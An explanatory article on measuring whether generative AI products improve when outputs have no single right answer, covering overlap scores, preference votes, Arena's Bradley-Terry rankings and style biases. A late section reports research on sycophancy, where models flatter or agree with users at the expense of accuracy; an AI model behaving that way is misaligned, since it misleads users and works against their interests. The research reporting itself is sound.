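# How to tell whether an AI product is improving when its outputs have no single right answer

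## What can "better" mean when there is no right answer?

Generative AI products write text, make pictures and draft plans at a user's request. Their makers keep changing them, for example by moving to a newer model, rewording the model's instructions, or connecting it to a search engine. After each change, the makers need to know whether the product improved. They can sometimes find out by counting correct answers, but often the outputs are open-ended, meaning that many different answers would be acceptable and no single one is correct.

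Arithmetic is easy to score. GSM8K, a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), consists of grade-school word problems with stored answers, and a program checks whether the model's answer matches. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, while only 13.0% used any human ratings. Some commercial tasks can be scored the same way. Andrew Ng's letter *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications* gives the example of a system that routes each customer email to a department. Someone labels a set of emails with the right department, and the team counts how many the system routes correctly. Software can be checked in a similar way because anyone can run the code and test whether it did the right thing, as the computer scientist Lydia Chilton points out in *How Do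 You Measure AI?* in Communications of the ACM.

A condolence letter has no single correct version. A good one might tell a story about the person who died, consist of two plain sentences, or offer to bring dinner on Thursday, and a letter that comforts a widow might embarrass a colleague. Summaries and pictures can be partly checked for correctness. A checker can catch a wrong figure in a summary, but which points belong in it depends on the reader. A checker can also confirm that a picture of a harbour contains a harbour, but not that the picture is good.

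### Scoring against a reference text

Researchers' early workaround was to collect a good human answer in advance and count how many words the machine's output shared with it. BLEU, which dates from 2002, did this for machine translation. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, set out the calculation. For runs of n consecutive words, usually with n from 1 to 4, the precision Pₙ is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference text. The score is then

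BLEU = b · exp(Σ βₙ log Pₙ)

where the weights βₙ are usually equal and b is a penalty for outputs that are too short. An output that shares no four-word run with the reference scores 0 unless the program applies a correction. For summaries, Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a related set of measures, which count the words, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with "ideal" summaries by people.

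Both methods cost little to run and make some sense in translation, where the source sentence determines most of what the output must contain. They work less well when the writer has more freedom. Suppose the reference reply to a customer is "Your refund will arrive within five working days." The reply "Your refund will not arrive within five working days" contains every word of the reference but has the opposite meaning. "We have sent the money back; expect it by Friday" may be an excellent reply, but it shares no words with the reference.

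Liu and colleagues found the same problem in chat. In one of their examples, a speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply declines and suggests something active, while the model's reply agrees and mentions a film about Turing. Either reply would be acceptable in conversation, but the model's gets a BLEU score of 0. Across replies to Twitter conversations, the best BLEU variant had a rank correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, and ROUGE had 0.12 (1 means the same ordering, 0 no relation). On technical chat about the Ubuntu operating system, no overlap score had a correlation distinguishable from zero. Disagreement among the raters cannot explain these low correlations, because when Liu and colleagues split the raters at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

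An obvious fix is to use more references. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, comparing each model's answer with every direct human reply (the median question had 14) and keeping the best match. Answers to the right question averaged about 22% on single-word BLEU, against 16.6% for answers taken from some other question, so the score was sensitive to whether an answer was on topic. But it hardly separated the five small models, which all scored between 21.1% and 22.6%, and the leader changed when the score used runs of up to four words. The models may really have been close in quality, since three other language models used as judges also separated them only weakly.

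In news summarisation, ROUGE scores have ranked two systems in the opposite order to readers. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, showed readers three summaries of each article, one of them by OpenAI's GPT-3. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best or tied for best on 58% of CNN articles, compared with 36% for BRIO, a system trained on thousands of reference summaries. But GPT-3 scored about 7 points lower than BRIO on ROUGE-L, and earlier work had treated gaps of 5 points as meaningful. The votes and the scores came from different sets of articles, so they can't be compared article by article. The likely cause of the disagreement is that BRIO had learned to imitate the style of the references, and readers preferred another style.

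Engineers who build products have largely reached the same view. The hamel.dev guide *AI Evals* advises product teams against using similarity scores to judge outputs in most AI applications. It gives the example of an estate agent's AI assistant that suggests viewings of homes that are not available, an error a similarity score will not catch.

### Three families of evidence

When there is no right answer, a team can still collect evidence about which output people choose, what users do with it, and what changes afterwards. "Better" means something different for each kind of evidence.

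In a preference vote, people see two outputs side by side and choose the better one, so "better" means that more people choose it. Goyal and colleagues applied the same principle to three summaries at a time. They deliberately didn't define a good summary, and asked readers to go by what they would like to see when browsing the web. The advantage is that readers can weigh accuracy, tone and length together without anyone having to write down the weights. But the result depends on who votes. All three readers of an article agreed on GPT-3's summary less than 30% of the time, and on more than 60% of the CNN articles at least one of them put BRIO's among the best. So even when a majority prefers one system, a large minority may be happier with the other.

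Behavioural metrics measure what users do, such as returning, retrying, editing or complaining. "Better" then means more of the actions the company wants, or fewer of the actions it does not want. The company does not have to ask users anything, and the data come from people doing real tasks. But the same action can have opposite causes. Someone may come back to an assistant within the hour because the first answer was useful, or because it failed.

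An impact measure records what changes for people or organisations because they use the product, such as whether a patient understood the instructions or a firm closed its accounts sooner. Chilton gives the example of a cold email, a message to a stranger asking for something. An AI system can write one that looks and sounds right, "but did that cold email get you the response you wanted?" Impact is usually closest to the reason for having the product, but it is slow to measure, and a good email can fail because the recipient was on holiday.

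### Proxies, reliability and validity

All three families consist of proxies, which are quantities a team measures because it cannot directly measure the quality it cares about. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is normal in evaluating generative AI, because concepts such as helpfulness are abstract and people disagree about what they mean. Drawing on the social sciences, they advise teams to define the concept explicitly before building the instrument that measures it, such as a questionnaire, a set of instructions for raters or a piece of software. AI researchers tend to combine these two steps. Separating them lets customers and others who could not debug the instrument take part in debating the definition.

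A poor proxy can do damage. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, and it used the cost of their care as a proxy for need. But patients with less access to care generate lower costs, even when they are just as sick. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, because Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with comparable needs.

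Any proxy can be checked for reliability and validity. A proxy is reliable if measuring again, when nothing has changed, gives about the same result. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers do not change that much in a year, so the score was unreliable. A proxy is valid if it measures what its users intend it to measure. It can be highly reliable without being valid. BLEU gives the same number every time it is run on the same texts, but on the Ubuntu chats that number had no detectable relation to human judgement.

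Benchmark papers often lack evidence on either point. Of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A valid measure may also not stay valid. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target.

A common way to check a measure's validity is to compare it with another measure of the same thing. If they disagree, one may be faulty, or the two may measure different things under the same name, and the disagreement alone does not show which. *SkillChain* (2026) tested one change to a shopping assistant with live users, with people comparing answers blind, and with an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' outputs). On practical requests for help, people strongly preferred the new version, but the judge found almost no gain.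 *SkillChain* concludes that the judge underestimated the improvement. That may be right, but it treats the human votes as the standard, and people may have liked something that the judge's scoring criteria left out.

### Stored prompts and live users

A second distinction, which applies to all three families, is when the measurement happens. An offline evaluation runs the new version on stored prompts before any user sees it. An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. Offline evaluation is quick, and a bad version harms nobody. An A/B test measures what happens in actual use, but it takes time and uses up a limited supply of users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports that each A/B test of a conversational assistant at Meta needs seven days to give a result, and that there are more candidate versions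 than test slots.

The Meta team therefore tried to predict the A/B results offline. They ran each candidate on 4,832 stored cases, and a classifier estimated how likely the user would be to return within six hours. A statistical step, fitted to past experiments, converted differences in those estimates into predicted changes in engagement. The team then froze the method and compared its predictions with 113 later comparisons from eight experiments. The full method scored 81.1% on F1, a measure that combines the share of its predicted gains and losses that were real with the share of real ones it found. It never predicted a gain where there was a significant loss, or the reverse. Using the classifier's estimates without the conversion step scored 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times.

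So an offline test can stand in for a live one to a useful degree, provided that someone has checked it against live results. Li and colleagues still use the A/B test to make launch decisions. Their offline score predicts engagement, a behavioural metric, so if more engagement does not mean better answers, a higher offline score does not either.

Answers to stored prompts can also differ from what users receive. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared repeated offline runs of two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the answers that participants got from the same models in their own chat interface. The two sets of answers differed on every dimension measured. The study used only 13 prompts and its models are now old, but its concern about personalisation applies to any product that adapts its answers to a user's history or profile.

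### An invented example: replies to customers

A hypothetical company uses an AI assistant to draft replies to customer-support messages. A staff member reads each draft, edits it if necessary, and sends it. To test a new version, B, against the current version, A, the company first has support staff compare pairs of drafts without knowing which version wrote which. It then randomly assigns incoming messages to A or B.

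| Evidence | What "better" means | Result | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference votes | Staff choose the draft | B wins 58% of blind comparisons | B |
| Behavioural metric | Staff send the draft unedited | 62% for B, 55% for A | B |
| Impact measure | The customer's problem goes away | 24% write back with the same problem under B, 21% under A | A |

The gap in the last row might be due to chance. With 500 messages per version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points either way, so a 3-point gap means little. With 5,000 messages per version, the margin shrinks to about 1.6 points, and the company would have to take the gap seriously.

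If the gap is real, one possible explanation is that B's drafts are smoother and more confident, so staff like them, trust them and stop noticing when a step is missing. The rise in unedited drafts would then partly reflect less checking, and the first two rows would share the same flaw. Another is that B's replies are friendlier, so customers who would have silently given up under A now write again. In that case B leaves no more problems unsolved than A does, and the impact measure is the misleading one, because a customer writing back is only a proxy for a problem that persists.

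The staff and the customers also want different things from a draft. With B, the staff make about 70 fewer edits per 1,000 messages, but about 30 more customers write back with the same complaint. Whether B is better depends on why those customers are writing again, which the three figures don't show, and on how much inconvenience to customers the company would accept to save its staff time.

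## How do pairwise votes become a ranking?

The best-known collection of preference votes comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a public website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. In what Arena calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the same two models answer any follow-up questions the visitor asks before voting, and the site picks new models after a vote.

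Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote. Visitors also bring their own prompts, so developers have no fixed list of questions to prepare for. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), an early paper on the site, stresses this advantage.

Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, most public models have an equal chance of being selected, but the site can show new and leading models more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it joins the leaderboard. Arena also discards some votes, for example when an answer reveals which model wrote it or when a user's voting pattern looks arbitrary.

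### From votes to scores

The simplest ranking would list models by the share of battles they won, but a model that happened to meet strong opponents would then look worse than it is. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical model from 1952 that turns many pairwise choices into one score per competitor. If θ stands for a model's score, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

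A model's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two models with equal scores should each win half their battles against each other, and the stronger model's chance of winning rises towards 100% as the gap widens.

Nobody observes θ directly, so a program estimates it by finding the scores that would have made the recorded votes most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. In practice this is a logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle is one row of data, with +1 in the column for the model on the left, −1 in the column for the model on the right, and 0 everywhere else. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

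Suppose model A beats model B in 60 battles out of 100, B beats model C in 60 out of 100, and A never meets C. The gap between A and B is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and so is the gap between B and C. A is therefore about 0.81 ahead of C, and the formula predicts that A would win 69% of battles between them. Arena relies on such inferences because it has too many pairs of models to test each one thoroughly. They assume that a single score can represent each model's strength, so a model that usually beats B will also usually beat any model that B usually beats.

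### Elo ratings and the 400-point scale

Arena publishes its scores in the range familiar from chess ratings, a change of scale that Arena calls purely cosmetic. With R for the rescaled score, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

People often call these numbers Elo scores, after the chess system. Elo uses the same curve but updates the ratings after every game, moving each player's rating by a constant, K, times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. Say A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B's predicted chance of winning the second game is then below half, so B's win moves the ratings slightly further than A's did, and B finishes about 3 points ahead. Bradley-Terry would rate them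 equally, because it fits all the votes at once and ignores their order.

Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but much less for a language model that stays the same. Arena started with Elo, found that the ratings varied considerably, and moved to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains. (LMSYS is the group that ran the site at the time.)

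The new method assumes that a model does not change, so LMSYS stopped pooling the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The older version scored 1201 and its replacement scored 1152. Users may have preferred the older version, but LMSYS listed two other possible explanations. Arena's visitors and their prompts might have changed, and the older version had no votes against models added after its removal. To find out, LMSYS put the older version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. Anyone comparing two versions of a product has the same problem if the votes for each come from different months.

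The 49-point gap between the two versions corresponds to a win rate of about 57%. The table converts other gaps to win rates and shows how many direct votes between two models it takes for the 95% margin of error to shrink to the size of the leader's advantage over 50%.

| Score gap | Leader's expected win rate | Direct votes needed to tell it from a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 50 |
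| 50 points | 57.1% | about 190 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | about 1,160 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 5 points | 50.7% | about 18,600 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the votes needed. These counts are on the low side, because chance can push the observed win rate below the true one. With 4,600 votes, a real 10-point lead would pass the test only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 9,500 votes.

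The leading models have similar ratings. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that Arena's first-placed model beat the twentieth 58% of the time, which works out to a gap of about 56 rating points. They say each pair of models typically receives tens to hundreds of votes, and each model receives thousands to tens of thousands.

Votes against other opponents also help compare two models, though less efficiently than direct votes. If two models never met, each would need about 9,300 votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength to match the precision of 4,600 direct votes. Against such opponents, a model that joins the leaderboard with the minimum 1,000 votes has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, and with 10,000 votes the margin is still about 7 points. So the order of two neighbours on the list that are a few points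 apart may well be due to chance.

### Correcting for known biases

More votes reduce random error but not a bias that affects every vote in the same direction. If Arena knows what causes a bias, it can add a term for that cause to the regression.

It did this in May 2026. Arena also lets visitors chat directly with a model, and since March it had been converting 10% of those sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. When it began to count these votes, it found two new biases, which Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes. Voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns of the conversation. With a term for each, the formula for these battles becomes

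P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_left − θ_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂))

Here z₁ marks a battle that began as a direct chat, and z₂ records whether either model shares an organisation with the earlier turns. The program estimates γ₁ and γ₂ from the votes, together with the models' scores. If the left-hand answer wins 53% of the time in converted chats between evenly matched models, γ₁ is about 0.12, which is equivalent to adding 21 points to the left-hand model's score. A model therefore gets slightly less credit for winning from the left than from the right.

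Correcting for the advantage from earlier turns is probably more important than correcting for the left-hand advantage, which largely cancels out if every model appears on each side in half its battles. But if a company's models are popular in direct chat, they would often be compared in conversations that the company's own models had started, and their scores would rise even if their answers didn't improve.

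Such a correction can also remove too much. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang use the same technique in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* to adjust for the length and formatting of answers, and they warn that it is only observational, so a feature in the regression may be correlated with real quality. Similarly, if people choose a company's model because it suits their kind of question, another model from that company may deserve to win more often in those conversations, and the extra term could treat part of that merit as bias.

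The two terms also don't correct for a change in what people ask. Arena notes that the converted chats contain longer, harder prompts and more coding. Adding these chats can change a model's score even if the model and its voters stay the same.

### What a single score hides

Even with unlimited votes and no bias, one score per model cannot always represent voters' preferences. Suppose 60% of voters rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third. If voters compare each pair equally often, the win rates are as follows.

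| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others by a clear majority, but B has the highest average, and the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, about 53 points ahead of A. Those scores imply that B beats A in 58% of battles, but it actually wins 40%. If C is removed, A leads B by 70 points, even though the votes between A and B haven't changed.

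B comes first because all the voters prefer it to C, and the fit gives each option a single score, so B's wins over C also raise it relative to A. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival a voter places below it, also puts B first. With 100 voters, B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, with unlimited votes on pairs drawn evenly at random, a Bradley-Terry fit always ranks the options by Borda count. If B and C met less than a third as often as the other pairs, the ordinary fit would put A first, even if no voter changed their mind. This is one reason Arena reweights its votes to make up for uneven sampling.

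B may be the right winner. Every voter ranks it first or second, whereas 40% rank A last, and someone choosing one model for a varied group might reasonably want the one nobody ranks last. But a company deciding whether to replace A with B only needs to know whether voters prefer B to A, so it should look at the direct votes between those two and ignore C.

In Arena's data, how two models rank relative to each other depends somewhat on which other models are included. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) recalculated the ranking from more than 100,000 Arena votes, leaving out one family of models at a time. Leaving out a family could move another model by one to four places relative to the models that remained. Some of that movement came from having fewer votes, since removing the same number of random battles also changed the ranking, but for several families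 the shifts were larger than random removal could produce.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trace the problem to what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data used in the fit. In the example, the hidden context is which of the two groups a voter belongs to. They illustrate the danger with an imaginary assistant that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so they vote for answers that leave it out. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 unit less useful to 80% of users and 20 units more useful to the other 20%. The average user gains 3.2 units, but the answer loses the vote by 80 to 20.

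A vote records which answer somebody preferred, but not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. So a better formula would not solve the students' problem. Their teacher or the company would have to find out who the users are and how much the information matters to them.

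The same paper tested hidden context on real votes, from a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers trained models on these votes to score answers, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained only on harmlessness votes scored the harmful reply higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both kinds of vote. But the harmlessness model did no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so discarding half the votes was not a solution. Estimating a range of scores for each answer did help. In one version of this method, the features of the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores on the mixed votes, compared with 77% and 89% when the two kinds were separate, a sign that the mixed votes contained more than one standard.

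### How few votes can change the leader

Confidence intervals describe what would happen if Arena collected another random sample of votes. A different worry is that the result depends on a handful of the votes it already has. To find out, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two closely ranked models. They removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, fitted the scores again, and checked whether the order had changed. Their results for human votes were:

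| Dataset | Votes | Removals that changed the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (80 prepared questions) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved a version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. In those votes, it had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A vote affects the fit most when it contradicts a confident prediction, such as that a top model will beat a very weak one.

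In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) repeated the exercise on the same 57,477 votes and needed to remove five votes, not two. Reversing three votes had the same effect. Neither team could try every combination, so even fewer changes might be enough.

These are the most damaging votes that a search could find, and losing votes at random has much less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. On all the other datasets, the leader kept its place in every trial. They also applied the search to basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. That doesn't imply the games were badly scored, because a few results can change the order when two competitors are nearly level.

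Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking may be sturdy because of its expert voters and carefully designed questions. But MT-bench compared only six models, and the gap between the top two also affects how sturdy the ranking is. The result therefore does not show that experts would have produced a firmer ranking of Arena's closely matched leaders.

Allowing for uncertainty makes a ranking harder to change, up to a point. When overlapping confidence intervals counted as a tie, changing the group in first place on Chatbot Arena required removing 29 votes instead of two. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test that required the challenger to finish ahead by more than both margins of error. Passing it took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

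The votes in the main Chatbot Arena test date from the GPT-4 era, and Arena's text leaderboard now has more than 5 million. With more votes, reversing the same gap in scores should require removing more of them, but a nearly tied pair could still change places after a small change in the data. Such a change can occur without deliberate manipulation, which is a separate problem. Arena regularly revises its rules for discarding votes, so if first place depends on two votes, it may depend on whether a filter catches them. When Arena made its filters more consistent in January 2026, it reported minimal changes in rank overall but warned that models and leaderboards with fewer votes might see larger swings in score.

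### What a ranking can establish

Arena now publishes a rank spread next to each model's place, giving the best and worst ranks consistent with the confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lower bound is above its upper bound. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper bound is above its lower bound. For example, suppose four models, listed in order of score, have intervals of 1494 to 1506, 1491 to 1501, 1482 to 1498, and 1464 to 1476. Each of the first three could rank anywhere from first to third, and the fourth could only rank fourth.

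So the ranking can separate the fourth model from the other three, but it cannot show which of those three is best. Checking whether intervals overlap is a cautious way to read the scores, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test would find a difference. For a choice between two models, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores is more informative than their separate intervals.

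If one model is 100 points ahead of another after thousands of votes, Arena's visitors very probably prefer its answers on the sort of prompts they bring. They may be rewarding qualities that other users would not care about, so a product for lawyers or children would need votes from its own users. The scores are also only relative. Adding the same number to every model's score would not change the predictions, so a list of poor models can look just like a list of excellent ones.

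A team comparing one new version with the old one does not need a leaderboard, because the share of votes contains everything that the Bradley-Terry model would use. In the invented customer-support example, staff chose version B's draft 58% of the time, a lead of about 56 points, and 150 independent comparisons would be enough to distinguish that from a tie. The model becomes useful when there are several versions and the team has not compared every pair equally often. LMArena has released its ranking code, which anyone can run on their own votes.

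A product can improve and still fall on a public list because a competitor released something better. The team should therefore keep the old version in the comparison and track the gap between it and the new one.

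## What do people reward when they vote?

A visitor to Arena reads two answers to a question and votes for the one they prefer at that moment. LMArena says its leaderboard shows which models people "genuinely prefer", and most votes are probably sincere, since visitors vote voluntarily and without pay. Using the votes as evidence of quality also requires assuming that people prefer the better answer.

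That assumption is safer for some qualities than for others. Someone who asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge can see at once whether an answer is clear and friendly, but they probably can't tell whether it is correct, because they asked without knowing the answer.

### Length and formatting

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high on the site, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tested whether presentation was the reason. Their method, style control, adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry regression, much as Arena later did for the left-hand position. The features are an answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the regression uses

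(A − B) / (A + B)

where A and B are the values for the two answers, and rescales the result so that the features are comparable. By this formula, 520 tokens against 500 is a difference of 0.02, but 40 against 20 is a difference of 0.33.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared to 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally rated models, an answer one rescaled unit longer would win 56% of the time, equivalent to a 43-point rating advantage. One more unit of lists would be equivalent to about 5 points. When length is left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rises to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

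The adjustment moved some models a long way (models can share a rank):

| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Voters might choose long answers because long answers are more accurate. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) partly checked this in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They took 128,317 English-language battles from 2024 and 2025 and had a language model score the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. They estimate that when two answers have the same accuracy score and are otherwise alike, but one is a standard deviation longer, a voter with average tastes picks the longer one 60% of the time. In their data, one standard deviation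 longer means very roughly three times as long.

Voters reward accuracy too, especially at the bottom of the scale. An answer that scores 7 for accuracy beats one that scores 3 about 73% of the time. But a perfect answer beats one that scores 7 only 57% of the time, even though a 7 allows a minor error or an unsupported claim. So the average voter punishes serious errors, but seems to reward making an answer much longer slightly more than fixing a small mistake.

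These estimates probably understate how much voters care about accuracy, because the accuracy scores are noisy. A second language model put more than half of the middling answers in a different band. A longer answer may also cover more of the question, which an accuracy score does not measure.

### Emotional tone

In April 2025 the site extended the method to tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a language model to sort answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to visitors who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and enjoy the result.

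The win rates don't take into account which models wrote the answers. If the strongest models are also cheerful, cheerful answers will win more often even if voters don't prefer cheerfulness. The regression does account for the models' strength, and its coefficients for tone (0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral) were much smaller than its coefficient for length (0.238). Adjusting for tone and emoji still moved some models, with Grok-3 falling and Claude 3.7 rising.

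### Should a ranking remove style?

One objection is that style is part of quality. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a long document without headings is tiresome to use. Length can also come from something valuable. In LMSYS's example, setting out the reasoning step by step may make an answer both longer and better.

LMSYS accept that an answer's style affects people's preferences, and that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation. They adjust for style to show its effect separately from that of content. The ordinary score predicts which model wins when models answer as they normally do, and the adjusted score predicts which would win if their answers had the same length and formatting, so neither is the "true" ranking.

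A product team can use the adjusted figure to check whether version B beats version A only because it writes longer answers. If so, the team could ask A for longer answers, which is usually cheaper than switching models, or it might decide that the extra length doesn't help its customers. Visitors to a website for comparing chatbots may like headings and bold text that would be out of place in a two-line reply about a refund.

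The regression is only observational, so an experiment would better test whether length itself wins votes. For example, people could choose between a long and a short version of the same answer. The effect may also vary by task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects on answers that use web search, and it went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit as the default for that leaderboard.

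### Agreement and flattery

Voters may also reward an answer for agreeing with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for its origin in human votes on pairs of AI answers. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they labelled the features of each answer, fitted a regression to the votes, and found that people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs.

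It is hard to isolate the effect of agreement using votes collected for other purposes, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined that they had written a post about a dispute, such as a quarrel over household chores. The posts came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the author was in the wrong. Each participant then read an AI answer, chosen at random, that either took the author's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

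| Effect of the sycophantic answer | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answer | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Science, reports the same pattern in three experiments with 2,405 people. The Decoder reported that telling participants the answer came from an AI made no difference, and neither did a neutral, machine-like tone.

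The live experiment may not show that people prefer flattery, because its non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have disliked the condemnation more than they liked the flattery, and balanced advice might have done better. Each person also talked to only one chatbot, and participants only said whether they would return, which may not match what they would do.

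*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a study that comes closer to a real choice. In it, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33.3% in an even split. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. At least some of them seem to have chosen the company they liked without thinking the advice was better, a difference that a single vote can't record.

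The effect is weaker in ordinary voting data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three collections of votes, including Arena's, and found that winning answers were only somewhat more validating than losing ones. Ties were common, and the widest gaps often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. One likely reason is that most Arena prompts are requests for information, writing, practical guidance or code, and relatively few are about who was right in a quarrel. Another is that both answers in a battle may already flatter the user, and if they flatter equally, a voter cannot favour the more flattering one. The unmodified model in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) was considerably sycophantic without being instructed to be.

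A team testing a general assistant may therefore see little sign of the problem in its overall vote. The team would be more likely to find it by looking separately at conversations in which users describe their own behaviour, beliefs or work.

### Whose preference is the average?

The coefficients above describe a voter with average tastes. Fradkin and colleagues also estimated how much the weight on each feature varies from person to person. A voter with average tastes would choose an answer with a table over the same answer without one 54% of the time, but 42% of people would rather not have the table. Similarly, 46% dislike emoji, while only 9% prefer shorter answers.

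These differences affect which model suits whom. Fradkin and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and compared ten models on nearly 5,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best on average, but another model would have suited 53% of the users better. The benefit of switching was often small for each user, though. If every user got the model that suited them best, they would prefer its answer to Gemini's only 55% of the time.

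The researchers could not follow the same people for long, so they treated every battle as if it came from a new person. Some of the variation may therefore come from one person wanting different things on different days. Someone who usually likes detail may want a single sentence when about to board a train.

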